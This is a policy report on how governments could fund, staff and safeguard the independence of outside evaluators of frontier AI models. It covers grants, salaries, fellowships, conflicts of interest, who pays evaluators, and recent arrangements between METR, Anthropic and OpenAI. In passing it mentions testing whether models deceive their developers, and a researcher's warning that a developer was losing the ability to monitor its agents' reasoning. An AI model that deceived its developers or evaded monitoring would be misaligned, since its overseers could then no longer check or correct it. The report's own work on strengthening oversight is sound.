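A start-up can receive up to 1 million hours on the government's graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. At an illustrative price of £2 an hour, that would be worth £2 million. But an evaluator that would have spent only £0.5 million on computing would much prefer £2 million in cash. Granting computing time makes most sense when the government's machines would otherwise be idle, because it then costs taxpayers little.

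OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give evaluators copies of their leading models, so evaluators can't run those models on a public supercomputer. They can use a supercomputer to test publicly downloadable models or develop new methods. To test the closed models, they have to buy tokens or accept free ones from the developer. A grant for tokens would therefore do more for a frontier evaluator's independence than processor hours of the same value.

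The British computing awards can also come with a right of first refusal, which the fund has agreed with some recipients, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*. Such a right usually lets the holder take up an investment before another investor can. It gives taxpayers a chance to share in the success of companies they helped, but it may deter other investors, who could spend weeks studying a company and then lose the investment to the government.

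### Singapore matches testers with customers

Singapore has concentrated on finding evaluators their first customers. In early 2025 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit the authority set up, paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations that use AI, including banks and a hospital. Each pair tested a real product, and the organisers published what they learned. In July 2025 they turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

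Many businesses don't know what testing they can buy. The sandbox addresses this problem, which also holds back demand in Britain. It also showed, for example, that few users had suitable test data ready and that testers often had to examine the steps inside a product as well as its final answers. A new testing firm that takes part gains a customer and a published example of its work, which may help it more than a small grant would.

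However, the participants volunteered, and they tested products built on AI models rather than the frontier models themselves. Matching can do little to help an evaluator whose subject is unwilling to take part.

### Small grants did better than large ones

The best evidence on public grants to young technology companies comes from the United States, where federal agencies must reserve part of their research budgets for small businesses. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied the Department of Energy's programme using applications from 1983 to 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those at the top. Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should have been similar apart from the grant.

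A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19% and roughly doubled its chance of earning any revenue. Second-stage grants, worth up to $1 million, had no measurable effect on venture capital and little effect on other outcomes. At these rates, 100 first-stage grants would cost $15 million and lead to nine more companies getting venture capital, at a cost of about $1.7 million in grants per additional company.

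Howell thinks the small grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which let investors see whether a technology was any good. The officials' rankings were a poor guide to which companies would succeed, so the award probably didn't work as a seal of approval. The effect was also larger for younger companies. These findings support making many small grants and relying little on the selection panel's ability to predict success.

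The US Air Force's conventional calls for proposals described a particular technology and invited companies to develop it. From 2018 it also ran open calls, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared winners with narrow losers in both kinds of call in *Opening up Military Innovation*. An open award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital by about five percentage points, and winners were also more likely to get military contracts outside the programme. Conventional awards had neither effect and mainly made a company more likely to win another conventional award.

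The open awards were also smaller, typically $50,000 compared with $150,000. They drew younger companies that had not worked for the military before and often had commercial products in mind.

Both studies count raising venture capital as a success, but a nonprofit that tests models for deception will never seek any, so a grant could produce an excellent test and still score zero. The studies are good evidence for funding firms that sell evaluation software, but weaker evidence for funding nonprofit evaluators. The reasons the grants worked probably still apply to evaluators. Like the companies studied, they need money to show that a method works, and officials are no better placed to guess which methods will work.

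Applicants to open calls tend to propose work they could sell later, so a government that wants a test no customer will buy has to request it specifically. It could make a few such requests alongside an open call for prototypes, and give larger second grants only to teams whose prototype another evaluator has managed to use.

### In-Q-Tel and the public investor

In-Q-Tel is the usual model for governments that want to invest in start-ups. The CIA set it up in 1999 as a nonprofit outside the agency to find young companies whose products intelligence agencies could use. It typically combines a small investment with a paid agreement to adapt the product, so the company gains a customer as well as a shareholder. Its best-known investment is Keyhole, whose mapping software became Google Earth after Google bought the company in 2004.

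In-Q-Tel reports that private investors put many dollars into its companies for every dollar it invests. This shows that it picks companies other investors like, but some of those investors would have invested anyway. No public study seems to compare its companies with similar ones it turned down, and secrecy would make such a study difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded. When few people understand a technology, it is hard to find investment advisers who have no financial stake in it.

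Research on government venture capital more generally is mildly encouraging. James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann studied companies in 25 countries and found that those with both public and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and were more often sold successfully or listed on a stock market. Companies with only public investors raised less. A government should therefore probably invest alongside private investors, although this would limit it to companies that private investors already want.

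### Why shares suit software better than evaluations

Suppose, with invented figures, that the government pays £2 million for a fifth of a company that has a one-in-four chance of succeeding and will be worth nothing if it fails. To break even on average, the government needs its fifth to be worth £8 million if the company succeeds, which means the whole company must be worth £40 million. If buyers pay five times annual profit for such a company, it must make a profit of £8 million a year.

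A firm that sells evaluation software might manage this, since each new customer costs it little. The evaluator in the earlier example has £100,000 left from each engagement after paying its staff, so it would need at least 80 engagements a year instead of ten, even before paying rent.

A nonprofit such as METR can't sell shares. It could set up a company to sell its testing software, but the staff would have a reason to build what customers pay for. Multi-year grants that cover salaries suit it much better, but most of the British schemes avoid that kind of spending.

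Investors can also change how an evaluator behaves. There are only a handful of frontier developers to assess, so an evaluator that has promised investors growth will soon run out of new customers. The easiest way to earn more is to sell its existing customers something else, such as advice on fixing the faults it has found. If it earns £400,000 from assessing a developer and £1 million from advising the same developer, an unwelcome finding puts £1.4 million at risk. Its next assessment will also cover changes that it recommended.

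Accounting firms also sold advice to the companies they audited. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after a huge accounting fraud, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of advice to companies they audit. Andersen was a partnership with no outside shareholders, so investors are not the only cause of this temptation.

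Listing on the stock market seems to make a rating agency more favourable to the companies that pay it. Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou studied the credit rating agency Moody's, which became a separate listed company in 2000. Its ratings then became more favourable to the companies that paid for them, relative to Standard & Poor's ratings. Moody's had sold ratings to the same kinds of customer before, so the change in ownership is a plausible explanation.

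A government can buy shares in an evaluator on the condition that the firm doesn't advise anyone it assesses. The condition should also apply to later owners, because the government will eventually sell. But this will lower the price buyers are willing to pay, so a fund that has to show a good return will be tempted to leave the condition out.

The Sovereign AI Fund would have a further conflict of interest. It owns shares in companies that develop AI, and it offers the companies it backs help with independent product validation. If the fund also held shares in an evaluator, that evaluator could end up testing a model whose failure would cost the fund money. If Britain wants to own part of an evaluator, a separate public body should hold the shares.

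## Training, recruiting and keeping evaluators

Grants and contracts mostly pay for people's time, so they achieve little if nobody suitable is free to do the work. In the summer of 2026 METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that it was struggling to hire researchers despite having raised plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, so low pay can hardly explain the shortage. Irwin (2026) warns in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that licensed evaluators would face the same shortage, and that training people may take longer than many supporters of licensing realise.

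### Which people are scarce

Model testers are probably the hardest to find. They must be able to do machine-learning research and notice misleading results, and developers want people with the same skills. A technology executive quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* lists AI safety researchers among the specialists that big companies recruit most aggressively. He says jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six months or more.

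Biology and cyber security have many more specialists, but few of them have tested AI models. METR now examines incidents inside developers, so it has advertised for investigators with a background in computer forensics (*Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*). An experienced penetration tester can probably learn to test models faster than a machine-learning researcher can learn to investigate a break-in, so short conversion courses for these specialists make sense.

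The pool of potential recruits is largest for audits of company practice, since accountants and safety inspectors already check records and interview staff. Research for the UK government by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that all AI auditors need to understand risk, regulation and the sector they work in. Governance auditors also rely on skills such as leadership, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of AI systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

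A programme that counts all of these people as "evaluators" could train hundreds of auditors without easing the shortage of model testers.

### How much they earn

| Employer and job | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| METR, technical staff, March 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 |
| UK AI Security Institute, researchers and engineers, September 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, a two-year security post, June 2026 | £70,179 to £85,000 |
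| OpenAI, head of preparedness, December 2025 | $555,000 plus shares |

The METR range comes from a job-board copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), and the UK AISI range comes from the institute's *Misuse Red Team*. OpenAI's head of preparedness runs the company's work on dangerous capabilities, so the job is far more senior than most of the others. A recruiter told TechTarget that pay for senior AI jobs in general now reaches $300,000 to $650,000.

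The highest salary at the UK AI Security Institute is about $193,000 (at $1.33 to the pound), a third less than the lowest at METR. London salaries are generally lower than Californian ones, and the institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, worth about £21,600 a year at the top level. Most US federal employees can't earn more than about $200,000 unless their agency has special permission to pay more.

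Nearly half of the institute's top salary of £145,000 is a "technical allowance" on top of civil service pay. An older advert in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist* offered the same total, but with a base salary of £68,770 instead of £74,605. Base pay has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the top researchers gained only a slightly larger pension contribution. TechTarget's recruiter estimates that AI salaries rose by 35% to 45% in two years. If that is roughly right, the institute's unchanged top salary is becoming less competitive.

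METR has done more to keep up. In 2024 it offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The bottom of its 2026 range is 59% higher and the top 20% higher, though the jobs are not identical. METR's *Careers* describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". But a nonprofit can't offer shares. Suppose a developer pays a researcher $400,000 in salary and $600,000 a year in shares (invented figures). If the researcher moved to an evaluator that matched the salary, their total pay would still fall by 60%.

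Because of the pay gap, evaluators lose people they have already trained. Someone who has spent two years testing unreleased models at public expense is more valuable to a developer than when they started. If a developer hires them, it may test its own models better, which is a real benefit, but the public loses an independent evaluator.

### Secondments and special pay

Borrowing people is the quickest way to recruit evaluators. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension. The UK AI Security Institute also takes people on secondment. A professor who keeps a university post may be more willing to accept lower pay for a year than to move permanently.

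Developers could lend staff too, and their staff would know the most about frontier models. But someone who expects to return to OpenAI shouldn't judge OpenAI's safeguards. They can help build testing software or train others instead.

Higher pay can also reduce departures within months, but it is expensive because managers can't tell who is about to leave, so they have to raise pay for people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose an institute gives 40 researchers an extra £50,000 a year, and five leave that year instead of 15. The rise costs £2 million a year, or £200,000 for each departure it prevents. That may be worthwhile if replacing an experienced tester takes a year.

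Raising pay at one evaluator can draw staff from another. METR's staff list includes Ryan Greenblatt, known for his work at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Such moves may suit everyone involved, but they don't increase the number of people working in independent evaluation. A government that funds higher salaries should count how many recruits come from developers, universities or other fields.

### Visas and vetting

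The UK AISI can already sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, which widens the pool. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle than visas. For the checks required for many sensitive posts, applicants usually need at least two years of recent UK residence, and for the highest level they usually need ten. The older job advert required the two-year check and a willingness to undergo the highest one.

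A foreign specialist might therefore arrive within months but wait two years before seeing classified material. Institutes can reduce the problem by separating out the work that requires access to secrets. For example, the team that attacks models' safeguards requires only a basic check before people start, although it strongly prefers those eligible for higher clearance.

In the United States, cost is also an obstacle. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for one year, on many new H-1B visas, the usual visa for skilled workers. The charge would equal 20% to 35% of a METR recruit's first-year salary. Exempting nonprofit evaluators would cost the government very little, because few people would use the exemption.

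### What a fellowship costs

A fellowship pays people to learn the work by doing it, usually for a year or two. Suppose a government funds 50 fellows for two years at £120,000 each per year, a total of £12 million. If 20 of them stay in independent evaluation, the government has spent £600,000 for each evaluator retained.

That figure changes a great deal with other assumptions, all of them invented:

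| What happens | Cost per evaluator gained |
|---|---|
| 20 fellows stay | £600,000 |
| 20 stay, but eight would have become evaluators anyway | £1,000,000 |
| 20 stay, and all 50 did work worth £70,000 a year while training | £250,000 |
| A bonus of £40,000 a year for two years persuades 30 to stay | £480,000 |

The bonus costs £2.4 million and keeps ten more people, at £240,000 each. That is much cheaper than training another ten, so funding a fellowship but not the years after it is probably a poor use of money. Fellows should also spend their time on real evaluations at a working evaluator, because the value of that work can more than halve the net cost.

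Fellowship programmes don't usually report how many of their alumni work for independent evaluators. MATS, a research training programme, says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but this figure includes safety jobs at AI developers such as Anthropic as well as jobs at independent evaluators such as METR. Some MATS alumni founded Apollo Research, another independent evaluator. A publicly funded programme should publish how many fellows still work for independent evaluators after one, three and five years.

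### The CyberCorps bargain

Since 2001 the United States' CyberCorps programme has paid for up to three years of a cyber security degree. In return, graduates must work in government, mostly for federal agencies, for as long as they held the scholarship. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan.

The National Science Foundation, which runs the programme, has reported that more than 90% of graduates found qualifying jobs. That is an impressive record of getting people into government, but it doesn't show how many stayed once they were free to leave. The programme also depends on the government having jobs to offer. In 2025, a federal hiring freeze and staff cuts left new graduates struggling to find qualifying work within the 18 months allowed, and facing large debts if they failed.

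An AI version should let graduates serve at approved nonprofits as well as government institutes, and cancel the debt if no suitable job exists. It would also have to account for frontier developers, which are richer and could pay off a fellow's debt as a signing bonus. The fellow in the example above would owe £240,000 after two years.

Degree programmes are the slowest way to train new evaluators. A new master's course might produce its first graduates in three years, and a doctoral programme in five or six, by which time many of today's tests will be obsolete. Degrees are therefore most useful for teaching subjects that will stay relevant, such as statistics, experimental design and security.

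### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government wants AI assurance to become a recognised profession. It considered certifying people, certifying firms' processes and accrediting firms, and gave priority to certifying people.

Common requirements for accrediting firms would be hard to write because their services vary so much and few technical standards exist. Certifying a process can be slow and expensive, and under the Common Criteria security scheme it took six months to a year on average. A certified firm would also find it harder to change its methods as better ones appeared. People's skills carry over from one method to the next, and the government could base a certification for individuals on existing qualifications in auditing, data science and cyber security. But it thought a regulated professional body might be premature, so it began with a code of ethics and a description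 of the skills required.

In June 2026 ministers announced the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do this work. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the other members include the national accreditation and standards bodies, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. In its first year the consortium is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, a skills framework, and a list of the information that assurers need from clients. By September all of these were under way, according to techUK's *One year on*. (techUK, the technology industry's trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group.)

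That is reasonable progress for three months, but the government had promised the consortium in September 2025, nine months before it began. BCS had called for registration before taking charge of designing the scheme, and professional bodies benefit from registers that people pay to join. None of the founding members is mainly an evaluator of frontier models, so the framework may suit someone who audits a bank's lending software much better than someone who tests whether a model deceives its developer.

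*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, is based on interviews with 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and how to apply it. They supported certification in general but disagreed about who should run it. Some wanted technical standards to make the work more consistent, while others had found that standards narrowed what they could examine.

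Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but disagreement about what the job involves is a good reason not to set a single exam. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which would also prevent a shortage of lawyers who can code from delaying the other tracks.

### The Cyber Security Council

Britain's model for the new profession is the UK Cyber Security Council, which the government helped to set up in 2021. The council has divided cyber security into specialisms, and it awards titles, up to chartered status, to people who meet its standard. These titles have given employers a common way to compare candidates who hold certificates from different companies.

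There is less evidence that the council has eased the skills shortage. In government surveys, roughly half of businesses lacked basic cyber skills before the council existed, and roughly half still did several years afterwards. This is a weak test, because the council mainly assesses specialists, while a small firm may just need someone who can set up a firewall. But no published study seems to show that the council's titles brought more people into the field or improved their work. A professional register for AI evaluators would probably help buyers recognise qualified people, but it may not add many more of them.

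### Certificates before methods

Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" qualification and want a licensed evaluator's status to depend on its staff holding it. They acknowledge that neither the criteria for the qualification nor the institutions to award it exist yet. They also point out that applying a method correctly doesn't make the method valid. For example, a staff member could pass an exam on how to run a deception test that doesn't work.

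The proposed model for renewal is a certificate that lasts two years. METR has found that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, it would grow almost elevenfold between exams. Good statistical habits would stay useful longer than knowledge of particular tests, which would soon be out of date.

Proficiency testing, which forensic laboratories use, is more promising. Analysts receive samples whose correct answers the organisers already know, sometimes mixed into ordinary casework so that analysts don't realise it is a test. Individual evaluators could be tested in the same way with planted flaws, which a government could also use to compare bidders for a contract. These tests show whether people find problems rather than whether they remember a syllabus, and the organisers can change the flaws every few months.

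A government could reasonably certify evaluators now in the settled parts of their job, such as handling confidential information, declaring conflicts of interest and reporting uncertainty. It shouldn't yet make a certificate compulsory for testing frontier models. If only half of the few people able to do that work had time to sit the exam, the rule would halve the supply of evaluators without improving the testing.

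### When evaluators and developers share staff

Talent policy can make evaluators less independent. Evaluators can most easily recruit experienced model testers from developers, and going back is the testers' easiest way to earn more. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, and the British institute advertises that its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. These people know where to look for problems, and some left because they were worried about what they had seen. But they may also be lenient with former colleagues or a possible future employer.

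Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), found that credit rating analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. But Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of a better job may also encourage careful work. An AI developer that wants to improve its safety testing would hire evaluators who find problems, though one that wants an easy report might hire more lenient ones.

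Waiting periods can help, but they need to be narrow when so few people can do the job. Suppose there are 40 evaluators, and 20 of them left developers in the past year, four from each of five companies. Barring those 20 from assessing any developer for a year would leave 20 evaluators. Barring them only from assessing their former employer would leave 36 for each of the five companies. The 12-month restriction in California's AB 1405 is the narrow kind.

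Restrictions on leaving are harder to get right. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised, but the United States has thousands of other banks. Under a similar rule, an evaluator who had assessed three of the five frontier developers could join only the other two during that year, which might deter people from becoming evaluators. A less restrictive rule would require evaluators to report any job talks with a developer and stop assessing it immediately, and would impose a waiting period only on those who lead assessments.

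The rule on shares should be stricter. A researcher who leaves a developer with $2 million of its shares would lose $20,000 if a damaging report cut the price by 1%. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should assess a company in which they or their close family directly own shares. Under that rule, the same researcher could still assess a rival and gain from a harsh report. Evaluators should therefore sell their shares in any frontier developer before assessing one. Those who can't yet sell shares in a private company can work on shared test methods in the meantime.

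A waiting period between jobs does not stop evaluators and developers' staff from thinking alike. Kalkar and colleagues describe the two groups as sharing friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. This could produce a "monoculture" in which both overlook the same problems. A fellowship that recruits only from the usual machine-learning departments would add to this risk. Reserving some places for people from fields such as aviation safety, clinical trials or fraud investigation would help, provided they work alongside experienced model testers.

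Rotation also keeps evaluators from growing too close to the people they assess, but it requires more staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and contrasted METR's six-person team at Anthropic with bank examiners, who work in larger teams and rotate. METR could replace two of the six each year and keep most of the team's knowledge of the company, but only if it can find two more people to send.

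## Who should choose and pay the evaluator

Rotating staff achieves little if a developer can replace the whole evaluator after a report it dislikes. Under the usual arrangement, known as developer-pays, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and normally also agrees the scope and has some say over what the evaluator publishes. These are four separate decisions, and someone else could make any of them. For example, METR takes no fee for its work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided to let it in. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law largely determines what the auditors examine and requires the companies to publish the auditors' opinions.

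### How developer-pays biases findings

Suppose an evaluator charges £400,000 for an engagement and keeps £100,000 after paying its staff (the figures in this part are invented). It hopes for five more engagements from the same developer, from which it would keep another £500,000. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing them by 40 percentage points, the report costs the evaluator £200,000 on average, twice what it earned from the job. The evaluator faces this incentive even if the developer makes no threats.

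Letting a developer choose its evaluator can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each rate a model's danger on a ten-point scale. The correct rating is 5, and their ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. A developer that could see all five ratings in advance and hire the most lenient evaluator would get a rating of about 3.8 on average. In practice it would know only the evaluators' reputations, so the bias would be smaller. Choosing the evaluator by lottery would remove this bias even if the developer still paid, but paying from a central fund would not remove it if the developer still chose.

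A developer can also steer an evaluation towards questions it expects to do well on, so every published finding may be accurate while the worst problem goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, a pressure that affects unpaid evaluators too.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The strongest evidence on changing these rules comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Before the experiment, the plants had always chosen and paid their own auditors.

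With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
3. The fee was fixed in advance, and was high enough to cover proper measurements.
4. Technical staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditor's readings, which the researchers call back-checks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more.

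Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful only about the plants that hadn't hired them, so they evidently already knew how to measure pollution.

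The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

The experiment introduced the lottery, the central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller improvement.

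AI also differs from pollution in ways that weaken the comparison. A chimney reading has a correct value and a legal limit, while a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer has neither. The plants had to admit an auditor by law, and the regulator could shut them down, whereas an honest report on a frontier model may change nothing if nobody acts on it. A lottery also needs several qualified entrants. Gujarat had many auditors, but perhaps two or three groups can test a model for deception well, and any with a conflict of interest has to drop out.

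Back-checks are probably the easiest part to copy. If an evaluator softens ten of its 100 test results and a second team reruns 20 of the 100 at random, that team has about a 90% chance of rerunning at least one of the ten. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model available, and the team would need to repeat each test enough times to rule out chance. Interviews and reviews of company records are much harder to repeat.

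In another experiment with the same regulator, the same researchers more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants. Average pollution barely fell, mainly because officials had already been concentrating on the worst polluters. This suggests choosing AI evaluators by lottery but letting people who know where the danger is decide what to examine.

### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which rate the risk that a borrower won't repay, had none of these safeguards before the financial crisis of 2007–8. The bank selling a security chose and paid the agency that rated it. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006, according to the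 official US inquiry into the crisis.

Poor forecasts of house prices explain some of those failures, so the crisis alone doesn't prove that payment corrupted the ratings. An earlier change in who paid for ratings is better evidence. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave the higher ratings on average. In 1974 Standard & Poor's began charging companies too, and its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

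Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from the banks. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind. Negotiators replaced this provision with an order to study the idea, and regulators never created the board. AI developers have been choosing their evaluators for only a few years and the sums are small, so they currently have fewer reasons to resist such a change, though that may not last.

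### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest current example of a developer paying its own evaluator. Anthropic said it was paying for Faculty's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, before it hired Accenture. By December, no pooled fund seemed to exist.

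Anthropic has written that evaluators need to be independent, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear whether Accenture meets this standard. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, so Accenture could easily afford to lose the evaluation contract.

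Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger problem. In December 2025 the firm agreed to train 30,000 of its consultants to help companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days earlier. A report that Claude was unsafe would hurt a product Accenture sells, and paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund wouldn't change that.

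### METR works without a fee

METR refuses developers' money for its risk assessments, and it told CNBC that OpenAI paid it nothing for helping investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

METR has published findings unfavourable to developers. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR published further criticism of Anthropic in November, after METR staff had moved into the company's offices.

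But refusing payment hasn't freed METR from pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. METR and its partner, Redwood Research, said they removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their admission is probably the clearest evidence so far that control of access can affect a report even when the evaluator takes no fee.

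METR's donors could also influence it. The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The November criticism of Anthropic counts somewhat in METR's favour, but an evaluator that relies on donations should expect questions about its donors.

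### Who controls publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals.

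Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that gave the company no veto over findings.

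Newer evaluators are in a weaker position. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, but it needs approval to publish. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review, Reuters reports. A trial period is a sensible way to check that an evaluator can keep secrets. But if Anthropic alone decides whether SecureBio has passed, SecureBio has a reason to be agreeable during the trial. An outside body could make that decision instead, based only on how well the evaluator protected information.

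One proposal would stop evaluators from working inside more than one developer at a time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent useful comparisons between companies and leave each evaluator with only one place to work. Keeping separate teams within one evaluation organisation would protect secrets with fewer drawbacks.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

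Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

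In an open letter on 8 October, the three researchers said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, Wang told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

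OpenAI gave a different account the next day, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter". In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to go ahead with outside assessors. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that OpenAI did not describe the breach, citing the privacy of employment matters.

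The public evidence doesn't seem to settle which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it can't fairly publish, and the researchers may not know everything it found. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That hadn't happened by December. OpenAI had named METR as one of its four embedded assessors in November, though this doesn't explain why it dismissed the researchers.

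The dispute matters to evaluators whoever is right, because employees will say less if they think talking to an evaluator could get them fired. An evaluation agreement should state in writing what staff may share and let them speak to evaluators without a manager present. It should also require the developer to report any disciplinary action it takes over those conversations to an independent body.

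### Four proposals for changing the rules

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay evaluators. Developers would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and rotate evaluators between developers after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. The fund could start quickly because it needs no new law. But the proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to set up the fund, and a company that disliked its evaluator could stop contributing.

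Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, has a similar weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

They would therefore make payment compulsory. One body, which need not be part of the government, would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect a levy from developers, assign evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the work. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough, and rotate the work where several evaluators qualified. A developer could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't pick one.

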